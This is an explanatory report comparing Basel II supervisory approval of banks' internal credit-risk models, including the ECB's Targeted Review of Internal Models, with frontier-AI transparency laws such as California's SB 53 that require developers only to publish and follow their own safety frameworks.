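# Supervisory approval of bank internal models compared with AI laws that require only published safety frameworks

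## Two ways for a regulator to rely on a firm's own risk assessment

Regulators of banks and regulators of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) both rely on firms' own risk assessments, but on very different terms. A euro-area bank that has built a statistical model of how often its mortgage customers default needs its supervisor's approval before using the model to calculate its legally required capital. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks. A large AI developer in California writes a document on how it will assess and reduce the catastrophic risks of its models, publishes it, and may apply it the same day. The state's law, SB 53, requires the developer to follow the document, but no official has to find it adequate first.

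Before a bank can use an internal model, it needs supervisory approval, which is formal permission given after the bank has shown that it meets set requirements. A supervisor here means a public authority with continuing access to a firm and discretion to demand changes. SB 53 is a transparency law, which requires AI developers to publish and follow their own safety documents but does not assign any authority to approve them.

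### Bank capital and internal models

A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, such as deposits and bonds, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is called capital. If a bank has lent €100 million and owes depositors €92 million, its capital is €8 million, and it can lose that much on bad loans before depositors' money is at risk. Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy (2026), in *Understanding the EU banking sector's capital framework*, note that supervisors require banks to fund themselves with more capital than they would otherwise choose, so that shareholders absorb unexpected losses. The case for requiring this is that a bank's failure harms other people too. Weber (2010), in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, notes that taxpayers pay for rescues and that losses spread through the financial system into the wider economy.

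Some loans are much riskier than others, so regulators multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight. The sum is the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA). According to the ECB, the basic minimum capital requirement is 8% of RWA. Loans of €100 million therefore need €8 million of capital if their risk weight is 100%, and €4 million if it is 50%. Authorities add further buffers. In 2026 the largest banks the ECB supervises face an average requirement of about 11.2% of RWA in the highest-quality capital alone, according to Dzezulskis and colleagues.

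The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, wrote *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), commonly called Basel II, as a standard for members to adopt in their own countries. Basel II gave banks a choice of two approaches to credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. Under the standardised approach, the rules set the risk weights, with support from outside credit ratings. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank uses its own rating system, and Basel II requires the supervisor's "explicit approval" for this approach.

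That rating system is an internal model, a bank's own means of estimating risk. For each loan or group of loans, it estimates the probability that the borrower defaults within a year (probability of default, or PD) and the share of the money owed that the bank would then lose (loss given default, or LGD). It may also estimate how much the borrower would owe at default. Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to a group of firms, with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 40%. It should expect to lose an average of €400,000 a year. Capital has to cover losses in worse years, and the bank calculates how much it needs by putting its estimates into a formula that the Basel Committee wrote.

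So the bank supplies the inputs to a formula that the regulator sets. Basel II did not accept the results of banks' full credit-risk models, which also calculate how losses combine across a portfolio. The Basel Committee left open the possibility of accepting them later, if supervisors could resolve their concerns about the models' reliability and comparability.

The Committee let banks supply the inputs because it wanted capital requirements to track risk more closely, and it hoped that banks would manage risk better if their own measurements helped determine those requirements. According to Weber, large banks had also become so complex by the 1990s that outsiders could not see their real risks, so regulators turned to the banks' own models to assess them. He thinks this exposed regulators to capture because it made them dependent on the firms they were meant to control.

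The arrangement also gives banks a reason to underestimate their risk. The Committee aimed to keep the overall level of required capital roughly unchanged while giving banks an incentive to adopt the more advanced methods, and for an individual bank that incentive can be large. If a bank with €100 billion of loans produces estimates that lower its average risk weight from 50% to 40%, its minimum capital falls by €800 million. The fall may reflect safer loans or only more optimistic estimates. Banks must therefore meet written conditions, called the minimum requirements, to enter the IRB approach and to keep using it.

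### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and frameworks

The AI laws apply to a small group of companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, have heavier duties.

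The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes ordinary harms such as biased hiring decisions or bad medical advice.

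A framework is the developer's own document setting out what the statute calls "technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Most of its logic is conditional. The developer names a dangerous level of capability, tests each new model for it, and states which protections it will apply if a model reaches that level. For example, it might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen needs stronger filters on its answers and tighter security around the files that contain the model.

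Companies were writing safety frameworks before any law required them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them that year. Legislators then made frameworks mandatory. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier-AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

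The Basel Committee said it did not wish to dictate the form of banks' risk management, and California also leaves the design of a safety framework to the firm. But the Basel Committee set detailed minimum requirements and expected each supervisor to check them, while SB 53 only lists the subjects a framework must address. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore comply by describing them accurately and following them.

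### Four levels of public control

Several laws and programmes use arrangements that fall between requiring a firm to publish a document and requiring it to wait for permission. These arrangements differ mainly in who judges the firm's risk work and what happens if the judgement is unfavourable.

| Level | Who judges the firm's work | Effect of a bad judgement before use |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers of the published document | None; a public authority may act later if the firm broke the law |
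| Outside audit | A private firm, usually against the law and the developer's own framework | None by itself; the findings can support later enforcement |
| Government review without a veto | A public body that tests the model or examines the firm's evidence | Advice, pressure or publicity, but the firm may go ahead |
| Approval before use | A supervisor | The firm may not go ahead, or may do so only on conditions |

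The levels can be combined. An IRB bank also publishes information about its risks and undergoes audits, and Basel II treats public disclosure as a complement to supervision. The AI laws have mostly started from disclosure, and legislators have found it hard to add more. SB 53's failed predecessor, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet objections. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would bring in independent audits nationally, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee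 this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Mandatory review can resemble approval even when the regulator has no veto. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, comments on a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models. Under an approval rule, by contrast, the firm has to wait while an understaffed authority works through its queue.

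Supervision is separate from these levels. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines it by two powers that grew out of bank oversight, which are gathering information from inside the firm and using discretion about how to respond. A supervisor could sit in on meetings and read internal test results for years without having to approve anything. Wills would have AI supervisors begin by spreading good practice between developers, and would let them delay deployments or revoke licences if serious risks appeared. An approval requirement goes further than this power to intervene, because the firm has to make its case first and cannot proceed until the authority approves.

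### A measuring system and a plan of conduct

The comparison between banks and AI developers is limited mainly by what a supervisor would be approving. A bank's internal model measures risk, and its output sets a capital requirement. If a bank assigns 10,000 borrowers a 1% probability of default, about 100 of them should default in an average year, and if 300 do, the supervisor has grounds to ask why. This check works less well for low-default portfolios, which have too few past defaults to test the estimates properly, but the supervisor can still compare the bank's figure with the standardised one. The later Basel III reforms turned that comparison into an output floor. Risk-weighted assets calculated with internal models may not fall below 72.5% of the standardised figure, a percentage cited in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026).

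A safety framework commits the developer to tests and responses, but it does not produce a number that determines how much protection the developer must have in place. Developers do publish test scores, but Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. A high score on a test of biological knowledge does not show who might misuse the model, what else they would need or how much harm would follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also found that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their possible real-world effects.

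Refusing approval would also affect an AI developer differently from a bank. A bank that is refused approval for its internal model uses the standardised approach and keeps lending, though it often has to hold more capital. A developer whose safety framework was refused would have no standard framework to use instead unless a public body had written one. Without one, the supervisor would have to choose between accepting a framework it thought poor and delaying the developer's work.

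Could someone supply the missing number? Mehta tries, with a set of measures modelled on bank capital rules. One of them, Effective Compute-at-Risk, multiplies three quantities:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training. A rates how far the model can act on its own, and R rates how widely it reaches other systems and users, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the most extreme system in the industry. A higher score would call for more testing, more independent audits or slower deployment. A supervisor could use this score, but the developer would have the same incentive as a bank to underestimate risk, since halving the estimate of R halves the score. There is also no record of past disasters to calibrate the score against. Mehta proposes standard tables and audit rights to guard against gaming, and concedes that a critic could call the measures "estimates layered on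 estimates" that give false assurance.

Mehta also lists ways the banking analogy fails regardless of the metric used. AI capabilities advance over weeks to quarters, which leaves less time for judgement than a credit cycle lasting years. A central bank can also lend to banks in a panic, but nobody has a comparable tool for an AI system that is already causing harm. The lack of such a tool makes a check before use more valuable, but it also makes a mistaken approval more harmful.

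### Approving a framework and approving a release

Under the IRB approach, a supervisor approves a rating system for a class of loans, and the bank can then make thousands of loans without asking again. The ECB (2025) explains that permission in the EU now applies to each exposure class, whereas it used to cover the whole institution. The nearest AI equivalent is approving a framework. A supervisor would judge the developer's methods once, review them again when they changed materially, and let the developer release models under them. Approving a release, by contrast, means that an authority rules on a particular model before customers get it. The IRB approach has no real counterpart to this, which would be like a supervisor ruling on individual loans, although one model release may matter far more than any loan.

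Some AI proposals focus on the developer and others on each new system. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses, which fits more easily with review of frameworks. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before deploying each new frontier system. Touzet and colleagues sketch a deployment certificate, for which regulators would compare the developer's modelled risk with a limit set in advance. SB 53 requires only disclosure at both levels. Developers must publish a framework and, no later than the deployment of each new model, a report on that model.

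Approving only the framework would leave a developer free to apply a sound plan badly to a dangerous model. Approving only releases would leave earlier internal use unreviewed. Developers often use new models inside the company first, and Mehta notes that these internal deployments tend to involve the most capable versions. The regulator might not examine such a model until the developer had used it for months in its own research.

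## How a bank gets approval for an internal credit model under Basel II

Under Basel II's internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a supervisor approves a bank's whole rating system, which includes all the methods, controls, data and computer systems the bank uses to assess credit risk, assign ratings and estimate losses. The supervisor could therefore refuse approval to a bank with a good statistical model if its records are poor or its loan officers override the model too freely.

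The original rules are in the Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2006), which combined the 2004 framework with other Basel texts and added nothing new. The minimum requirements are now in *IRB approach*, chapter CRE36 of the Committee's current rulebook, mostly in the same words. Neither text sets out an application procedure, so each supervisor develops its own and the steps vary between countries. In every country, the bank must satisfy its supervisor that its model predicts well and will not distort its capital requirement.

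Suppose a bank has €10 billion of loans to companies with no outside credit rating. It uses the standardised approach and wants to switch to its own estimates. It can apply for the foundation or the advanced version of the IRB approach. In the foundation version, it estimates PD and the rules supply the other main inputs. In the advanced version, it also estimates LGD and exposure at default (EAD), the amount a borrower would owe at default, and has to meet further requirements for both.

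### What half a percentage point is worth

Under the standardised approach in Basel II, a loan to an unrated company has a risk weight of 100%, so a loan of €100 million needs €8 million of capital. Under the IRB approach the requirement for the same loan depends on this formula:

K = [LGD × N(G(PD) / √(1 − R) + √(R / (1 − R)) × G(0.999)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

K is the capital required for each euro lent, and multiplying it by 12.5 gives the risk weight. M is the maturity of the loan in years. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. Two further quantities depend only on PD. The correlation R represents how far borrowers' fortunes move together with the economy, and b adjusts for maturity:

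R = 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) + 0.24 × e^(−50 × PD), to a very close approximation

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

The expression inside N turns the average default rate into the rate for a very bad year, one so bad that only one year in a thousand should be worse. The formula multiplies that rate by LGD to get the loss in such a year. It then subtracts the loss the bank expects in an average year, which Basel II treats separately, and scales the rest for maturity. For an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, two different estimates of PD give these results:

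| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default rate in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Loss after subtracting the average year's loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity factor | 1.260 | 1.334 |
| Capital requirement K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital for a €100 million loan | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |

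Halving the PD cuts the capital for this loan by about a quarter, or €1.8 million. Across €10 billion of similar loans, the saving is about €182 million. The Basel Committee also planned to multiply IRB risk weights by a scaling factor, which it estimated at 1.06. This would raise the loan's two risk weights to about 98% and 74%. At a PD of 1%, the bank would therefore gain very little by leaving the standardised approach, and nearly all the benefit of approval depends on the lower PD estimate. Capital is even more sensitive to LGD. It changes in proportion to LGD, so a bank on the advanced approach that lowers its LGD from 45% to 40% cuts its capital by a ninth, whatever the PD.

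A bank may not be able to tell from its own records which PD is right. In a grade of 200 borrowers, a true PD of 1% produces an average of two defaults a year, and 0.5% produces one. But if the true PD is 1%, there is still about a 40% chance of no more than one default in a given year. Over five years, the chance of five defaults or fewer, which would fit the lower figure, is about 7%. That calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, which they do not in a recession. A bank can therefore believe the lower estimate in good faith for years, and it has a financial reason to do so. Someone who gains nothing from a low estimate is better placed to assess what the evidence supports.

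### Self-assessment and the application file

The bank first compares its systems with the minimum requirements and lists where they fall short. A draft US rule from the Federal Reserve required a bank to turn this gap analysis into a written plan approved by its board of directors. The plan had to describe how the bank would close each gap, set measurable milestones and delivery dates, and show that the bank had budgeted the resources. Such a plan lets a supervisor check progress long before there is a finished model to examine.

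The bank's leaders are also responsible for a premature application. In its revised guide to internal models, the ECB (2025) clarified what senior managers and the board must do to ensure that an application is ready before submission. This saves time for both the bank and the supervisor, whose examiners would otherwise have to do the bank's quality control on an incomplete file.

The bank must document how its rating system works and why it chose that design. For a statistical model, it must set out the theory, assumptions and data sources. It must also report tests on borrowers and periods not used to build the model, because a model can closely fit the data it was built on and still predict badly. The bank must state any circumstances in which the model does not work effectively. These requirements also apply to a model bought from a vendor, even if the vendor regards the method as a trade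 secret. The Basel Committee places the burden of satisfying supervisors on both the vendor and the bank.

Under Basel II, the file also included a plan for extending the IRB approach to the rest of the banking group, and the supervisor had to agree to the plan. A bank could phase in the approach, but once it used IRB for a class of loans in one business unit, it had to use it for all loans of that class in that unit. Otherwise it could have used its own estimates only where they lowered its capital requirement, and the standard risk weights for the other loans. Basel II also barred the bank from moving loans between parts of the group during the transition in order to reduce its capital requirement.

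### What the supervisor examines

Examiners compare the file with the minimum requirements and then with what the bank's staff do. In the euro area, they usually do this through an on-site investigation. The ECB carried out 74 of these in 2025, more than 90% of them after a bank requested initial approval of a model or a material change to one (ECB, 2026). Each of the main requirements addresses a particular way an estimate can go wrong.

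A bank must have at least seven grades for corporate borrowers that have not defaulted and one for those that have. With only two or three broad grades, the bank could replace safer borrowers with riskier ones in the same grade, and its capital requirement would not change until more borrowers defaulted. A bank with seven grades could still put nearly every borrower in one of them, so the Basel Committee also forbids excessive concentration in a grade unless the bank has convincing evidence that the borrowers in it carry much the same risk. A grade marked with a plus or minus sign counts as a separate grade only if the bank has described it fully and estimated its probability of default separately.

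All banks must also define default the same way. A borrower is in default if it is more than 90 days late on a material payment, or if the bank thinks it unlikely to pay in full without measures such as seizing collateral. Supervisors can extend the 90 days to as many as 180 for some loans to individuals and public bodies. Without a common definition, a bank could lower its PD estimates by waiting longer to classify borrowers as in default.

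A bank must set the PD for each grade as a long-run average of yearly default rates, using at least one data source that covers five years or more. For corporate LGD and EAD, the minimum is seven years. The bank must use longer records if they exist and are relevant, and its PD data should contain a representative mix of good and bad years. Suppose 0.5% of a grade's borrowers default in each of four good years and 3% default in a recession year, for a five-year average of 1%. If the bank leaves out the recession year, the average falls to 0.5%, and the capital for the €100 million loan falls from €7.4 million to €5.6 million.

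Basel II let national supervisors relax the minimum data requirement at the start. For PD estimates on corporate loans under the foundation approach, a bank could begin with two years of data, and the minimum then rose by one year in each of the next three years. A model that entered use at the beginning of 2007 might therefore have drawn on defaults from only 2005 and 2006, just before the financial crisis. The relaxation let the system start on time but weakened the check on early estimates, which needed it most.

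A bank must add a margin of conservatism to its estimates that reflects the likely range of error, and the margin must be larger where the data or methods are worse. This matters most for low-default portfolios. If 100 borrowers go through five years without a default, the observed default rate is zero, but a true PD of 0.3% would produce that record more than one time in five. The margin stops a bank from treating a lack of recorded defaults as evidence that its loans are safe. But the Committee gives no formula for the margin, so two supervisors could reasonably demand different ones. In December 2022, the Committee applied the same reasoning to climate risk, for which past defaults are a poor guide. Banks should first try to include the effects of climate change directly in their estimates, and should add a margin where the data are scarce or unreliable.

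To qualify, a bank must have used, for at least three years, a rating system broadly in line with Basel II's requirements. A new system might seem well designed but fail when loan officers apply it under pressure to approve deals. Three years of use also give the supervisor a record of ratings that the bank assigned before it knew which borrowers would default. Improving the system does not restart the three years, because a restart would penalize banks for correcting mistakes.

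A bank's written rating criteria must be clear enough for internal auditors and supervisors to replicate its ratings. An examiner can apply the criteria to a sample of loan files and check whether the resulting grades match the bank's. If they do not, the bank's grades depend on unwritten judgements that nobody outside the lending team can check. The Basel Committee requires enough human judgement to take account of information that the model leaves out, but the bank must say who may override the model, record each override and track how the overridden ratings perform. These records would show whether borrowers upgraded by bank officers later defaulted more often than their new grades implied.

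Loan officers often benefit from making loans, so someone who does not stand to gain from the loan must assign or approve the rating. A separate credit risk control unit must run the rating system. At least once a year, the bank must compare the defaults in each grade with the estimated probability of default, and it must raise the estimates if defaults keep exceeding them. It must decide in advance how large a gap would call an estimate into question, so that people who want to keep the estimate can't explain away each bad year.

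The Basel text requires the credit risk control unit to be separate from the people who make loans, but the same unit helps to develop, select and validate the models, so it may end up assessing its own work. A yearly review by internal audit, or an equally independent function, provides some protection. Basel II also noted that some national supervisors might require an external audit, but CRE36 omits that sentence. The ECB's 2025 guide refined its expectations for both validation and internal audit, which suggests that the general Basel wording left supervisors and banks too much to settle.

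The board of directors, or one of its committees, and senior management must approve all material aspects of the rating system. Directors need only a general understanding of how the system works, but they must understand its reports in detail, and those reports must compare actual defaults with expected ones. Senior managers need to know more about the system and must approve any material difference between the written procedure and actual practice. Otherwise, a small group of specialists could run a system that determines hundreds of millions of euros of capital while the people answerable for the bank don't know that its estimates are becoming less accurate.

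The bank must also run a stress test to estimate how its capital requirement would change if the economy deteriorated, since estimated default probabilities tend to rise just when losses are using up capital. The bank chooses the test, subject to the supervisor's review. The Basel Committee asks only that the test be meaningful and reasonably conservative, and gives two consecutive quarters of zero growth as an example, so a bank could pass with a scenario far milder than the recession years in its own data.

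### The use test

Under the use test, a bank's ratings and its estimates of default and loss must play an essential role in its loan approvals, risk management, internal capital allocation and governance. The Basel Committee does not accept a system that a bank designed only to qualify for the IRB approach and uses only to calculate its capital requirement.

The test guards against a bank keeping two sets of estimates, a cautious one for lending decisions and an optimistic one for the supervisor. If our bank tells its supervisor that a company has a PD of 0.5%, it has to rely on much the same estimate when it decides whether to lend and at what interest rate. If the true PD is 1%, the bank will charge too little and lose money on the loan, so an estimate that is too low harms the bank as well as benefiting it.

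The estimates a bank uses in lending can differ from those it uses to calculate capital. For example, a bank pricing a seven-year loan needs the probability of default over seven years, while the capital formula uses the probability over one year. The bank must document the difference and show the supervisor that it is reasonable. Examiners can check loan applications, credit limits and committee minutes for evidence that the bank uses its estimates in practice. This evidence is harder to produce just for an inspection than a policy document is.

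The use test is less effective when a bank honestly underestimates its risk. A bank that believes its borrowers are safe will use the same low PD everywhere and pass. It may also win business by charging less than its competitors and save capital immediately, years before defaults reveal the mistake. The test therefore makes it harder for a bank to deceive its supervisor, but the supervisor still needs the data requirements and the comparison with actual defaults to check whether the estimates are accurate.

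### Parallel calculation

Before a bank uses a new model to calculate its capital, it can run the model alongside the existing method and compare the results. Basel II required this when it replaced the Basel Committee's 1988 rules. Under the Committee's timetable, banks moving to the foundation approach would calculate their capital under both sets of rules for a year from the end of 2005. Banks moving to the advanced approach would spend that year on parallel calculations or impact studies, followed by another year of parallel calculation.

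During such a period, errors do little harm because the old method still sets the capital requirement. A missing data feed or a misclassified group of loans will show up as an odd result. The supervisor can see how much capital the bank stands to save, and ask why before the bank can pay that money out to shareholders. The Committee also intended to use the results to set the scaling factor.

After the parallel period, Basel II limited how quickly a bank's capital requirement could fall. A bank on the foundation approach could not go below 95% of the old requirement in the first year, 90% in the second and 80% in the third. Banks on the advanced approach started a year later, at 90%. For our bank, with €10 billion of loans, the 1988 rules would require about €800 million. If its approved model produced a PD of 0.5% throughout, the formula would require €557 million. Leaving aside provisions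 and deductions, the floor would keep the requirement at €760 million, then €720 million, then €640 million. This would limit the effect of a mistake in the model while the supervisor watched how it performed.

The Committee set these dates for the introduction of Basel II and did not require every later applicant to run parallel calculations. It did say that supervisors should continue to apply floors to banks that switched later. The draft US rule was stricter and required each bank to complete a satisfactory parallel run of at least four consecutive quarters before entry. US banks ended up waiting much longer than four quarters.

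### The decision and its conditions

At the end of the examination, the supervisor can approve the model, refuse it or approve it with limitations. A limitation is a restriction or add-on that stays in place until the bank fixes a defect. Supervisors can use limitations for the many models that are neither good enough to approve outright nor bad enough to reject. If examiners thought that our bank had based its PD of 0.5% on too few recession years, they might add 20% to its risk-weighted assets until it collected better data. The capital for the €100 million loan would then rise from €5.6 million to €6.7 million, which would give the bank a reason to collect the data.

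A refused bank can keep lending under the standardised approach, which makes the threat of refusal more credible. It can also reapply once its data have improved.

Under Basel II, a bank that had adopted the IRB approach could voluntarily return to a simpler one only with its supervisor's approval and in extraordinary circumstances, such as the sale of a large part of its lending business. Otherwise, banks could have switched each year to whichever approach gave the lower capital requirement. But the ECB now encourages banks to return to the standardised approach for portfolios that are small, have little representative data or need models that are expensive to maintain.

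### Changes to an approved model

A bank keeps revising its model after approval as borrowers change, new data arrive and it finds better predictors. If it could do so freely, it could submit a cautious model for approval and relax it later. The Basel Committee therefore requires the bank to keep a record of each change and the reasons for it, so that supervisors can identify everything that has changed since their last review. EU rules also require the bank to get the ECB's approval for a material model change, such as a significant change in a key assumption, and for a material extension, such as applying the model to a new portfolio. The bank only has to notify the ECB of smaller changes and extensions.

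Until 1 October 2026, a bank seeking approval for a material change to its model had to wait for the ECB's assessment and keep both the old and new models running in the meantime. It can now generally use the changed model soon after submitting a complete application. The bank's internal control function must first credibly confirm that the new version complies with the rules and that the bank is ready to use it. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still require an investigation before the change takes effect.

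If a change lowers risk weights, the safeguard is again a floor, set at 98% of their current level until an on-site investigation has examined the new model. If our bank replaced a model that gave its loan a PD of 1% with one that gave 0.5%, the risk weight would at first fall from 92.3% to only 90.5%, rather than to 69.6%. The bank would save about €0.15 million of capital, and saving another €1.7 million would depend on what the investigators found. For a material extension, the floor is 100% of current risk weights, so the bank saves nothing before the investigation.

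This arrangement separates using a model from profiting from it, so the bank can manage its loans with its best current model and the supervisor does not have to hurry. But the ECB now relies on the bank's own control staff to catch errors that a floor cannot prevent. For example, a flawed change might rank borrowers wrongly without lowering the average risk weight, and the bank would lend based on those rankings in the meantime. The consultancy KPMG warns banks that a later investigation could still force them to reverse a change.

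On the day the ECB announced its reform, the European Banking Authority, which writes the detailed technical standards, published new criteria for separating material changes from minor ones. These rely more on numerical thresholds, and the ECB expects them to substantially reduce the number of changes that need approval. KPMG pointed out that the criteria would apply only after the EU had endorsed them. Numerical thresholds are easier to apply than a judgement about importance, but they give a bank an incentive to divide one large change into several small ones.

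### Keeping approval and losing it

A bank must show that it meets the minimum requirements "at the outset and on an ongoing basis". It must review its estimates every year and refresh borrowers' ratings at least once a year, or sooner if important news arrives. The supervisor monitors the model, partly by comparing it with those of other banks. If our bank gives a group of companies a PD of 0.5% and its competitors give similar companies 1%, the supervisor has a reason to investigate, although the competitors might be wrong. Continuing review also protects against mistakes in the original decision, and the ECB later found defects in models that supervisors had already approved.

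A bank that falls short does not automatically lose its approval. The Basel Committee allows it either to demonstrate that the failure has no material effect on its risk or to ask the supervisor to approve a plan for returning to compliance within a reasonable time. While the failure lasts, the supervisor considers whether the bank should hold additional capital. The additional capital matters because repairs to data and computer systems can take years, during which the bank would otherwise keep the benefit of the model.

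If the bank does not produce an acceptable plan, or does not carry it out properly, the supervisor must reconsider whether the bank may use the IRB approach. The Committee is stricter about disclosure, and a bank that fails to publish the required information is ineligible for the approach. Publication is one of many conditions for approval, and a bank that met only that condition would fail the first examination of its model.

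## What the European Central Bank found in models already approved

By 2016, some euro-area banks had been using approved internal models to calculate their capital requirements for nine years. National supervisors had approved many of these models before the ECB took over direct supervision of the largest banks in 2014. The ECB then re-examined the models in its Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM), which ended in April 2021. Since most of the models had already passed a supervisor's examination, the review also tested how much those examinations had missed.

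### Why the ECB looked again

The ECB's review grew out of doubts about banks' internal models after the financial crisis of 2007–09, according to its final report, *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). Banks' models produced different risk weights for reasons unrelated to the riskiness of their loans. The models had also become so complex that supervisors found it increasingly hard to tell whether they captured risk correctly. The ECB wanted to check that approved models complied with the law and to make supervisors in different countries apply that law consistently.

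The review covered 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of all banks the ECB supervises directly. Only 31 had models for market risk (losses when the prices of traded assets move) and eight had models for counterparty risk (losses when the other party to a derivative or similar contract defaults), so the ECB could inspect nearly all of those models. There were too many credit models to inspect them all, so the ECB chose them by how much lending they covered and how poorly they seemed to perform, judging from banks' own validation and audits, comparisons between banks, and earlier inspections. The 161 credit investigations covered 66% of the relevant lending.

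The ECB wanted a sample representative enough to compare banks, but it also favoured models that were already under suspicion, so the results may overstate the defects in an average approved model. Of the 200 investigations, 81 also assessed model changes that banks had applied to make, so some of the defects may have been in new versions that no supervisor had yet approved.

### A common inspection method

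National authorities staffed most of the investigations, according to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*. Those authorities had interpreted the same EU rules in different ways, so inspectors from two countries might have judged the same model differently. The ECB therefore first wrote down its own interpretation in a guide to internal models. It published a first version in February 2017, just before the inspections started, and a consolidated one in October 2019, when they were nearly over. A public consultation in between drew 1,103 responses, so banks were still debating the details of the guide while inspectors were applying it.

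Every team used the same data requests and tests, and specialists in each type of risk advised the teams during their visits. Experts from the ECB and from a national authority not involved in the inspection checked each draft report. The specialists then compared the finished reports across banks and added defects that individual teams had missed. The ECB also prepared its decisions in batches so that similar defects would lead to similar orders.

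In ordinary approval, an examiner sees one model at a time and can't easily tell whether a bank's assumptions are unusually optimistic. These comparisons made up for that weakness, but they could not protect against a mistake in the ECB's own interpretation, because every team would have repeated it.

### Findings, obligations and limitations

The 200 investigations produced more than 5,800 findings. A finding is a defect that the supervisor wants the bank to correct. The ECB grades findings from F1 to F4 by their actual or potential effect on the bank's finances, capital, governance or control of risk. About 30% of the findings were in the two most severe grades.

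The ECB required banks to correct defects by imposing obligations, which are binding orders with deadlines. If a bank had made a reasonable choice but explained it badly, it might only have to document or justify that choice. If the evidence was missing, the bank had to supply it or change the model. If the model plainly broke a rule, the bank had to change it. More than 40% of the obligations had deadlines of 12 to 18 months, a quarter had shorter deadlines, and the rest had longer ones. A bank that missed a deadline could lose its permission to use the model. If a bank had departed only from guidance that was not yet binding, the ECB made a recommendation, which had no legal force.

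The ECB attached limitations to stop banks from benefiting from an underestimate in the meantime. These took effect at once and lasted until the ECB confirmed in writing that the bank had met the linked obligations. A limitation could stop the bank from using the model for certain loans, add a percentage to the model's estimates or set a minimum value for them.

Suppose a bank estimates an LGD of 30% on unsecured loans to companies, and inspectors doubt the figure. The ECB could set a floor of 45%, the standard value in the foundation approach. The capital requirement for a €100 million loan with a PD of 1% would then rise from €4.9 million to €7.4 million. The bank could lower the requirement again by repairing its model, or it could apply to return to a simpler approach. Because the bank kept this choice, the ECB considered a floor less severe than withdrawing permission to use the model.

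The review led to 253 decisions, 55 of which the ECB was still issuing when it published its report. Of these decisions, 74% contained at least one limitation and 30% approved a material model change. The ECB estimated that the limitations and approved changes would together raise RWA by about €275 billion, or 12% of the RWA that the inspected models covered. At the basic minimum of 8%, that is €22 billion of extra capital. The median increase per investigation was 10% and the average was 26%, so some models needed far larger corrections than most.

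The €275 billion does not measure how wrong the models were. It includes the effects of approved model changes, which could lower RWA as well as raise it, and of some limitations that guarded against uncertainty without correcting a known error. It leaves out the effect of later repairs, which the ECB couldn't predict because each bank would decide how to make them. It also leaves out the effect of banks improving their models, withdrawing applications or choosing simpler approaches because they knew inspectors were coming.

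### Errors in models with plenty of data

Households and small firms default often enough to give banks a useful record. The ECB inspected models for these loans in 85 investigations and concluded that banks were generally able to build adequate models. In more than 70% of the investigations, it made no severe finding on how the bank calculated default rates. But it made at least one severe finding on some aspect of probability of default (PD) in 67% of them, and at least one on loss given default (LGD) in 95% of those that examined it.

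Some of the errors were simple. The rules require a bank to average its yearly default rates, but inspectors found several cases in which a bank had instead divided all its defaults by the sum of its yearly borrower numbers. This method gives the most weight to the years with the most borrowers, which for a growing bank are often later years with low default rates. The ECB gives a hypothetical example of a bank that grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years, while its yearly default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. The average of the seven yearly rates is 3.1%. Dividing the bank's 280 defaults by 10,300, the sum of its yearly borrower numbers, gives 2.7%, an estimate about 11.5% too low.

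LGD is harder to estimate because the bank has to follow each defaulted loan, sometimes for many years, and count everything it recovers. Borrowers who default may later resume payments. In half of the cases, banks assumed a figure for their losses on such loans, sometimes zero, instead of calculating it. When a bank had given a struggling borrower easier terms, it usually left the cost of the later or smaller payments out of its losses.

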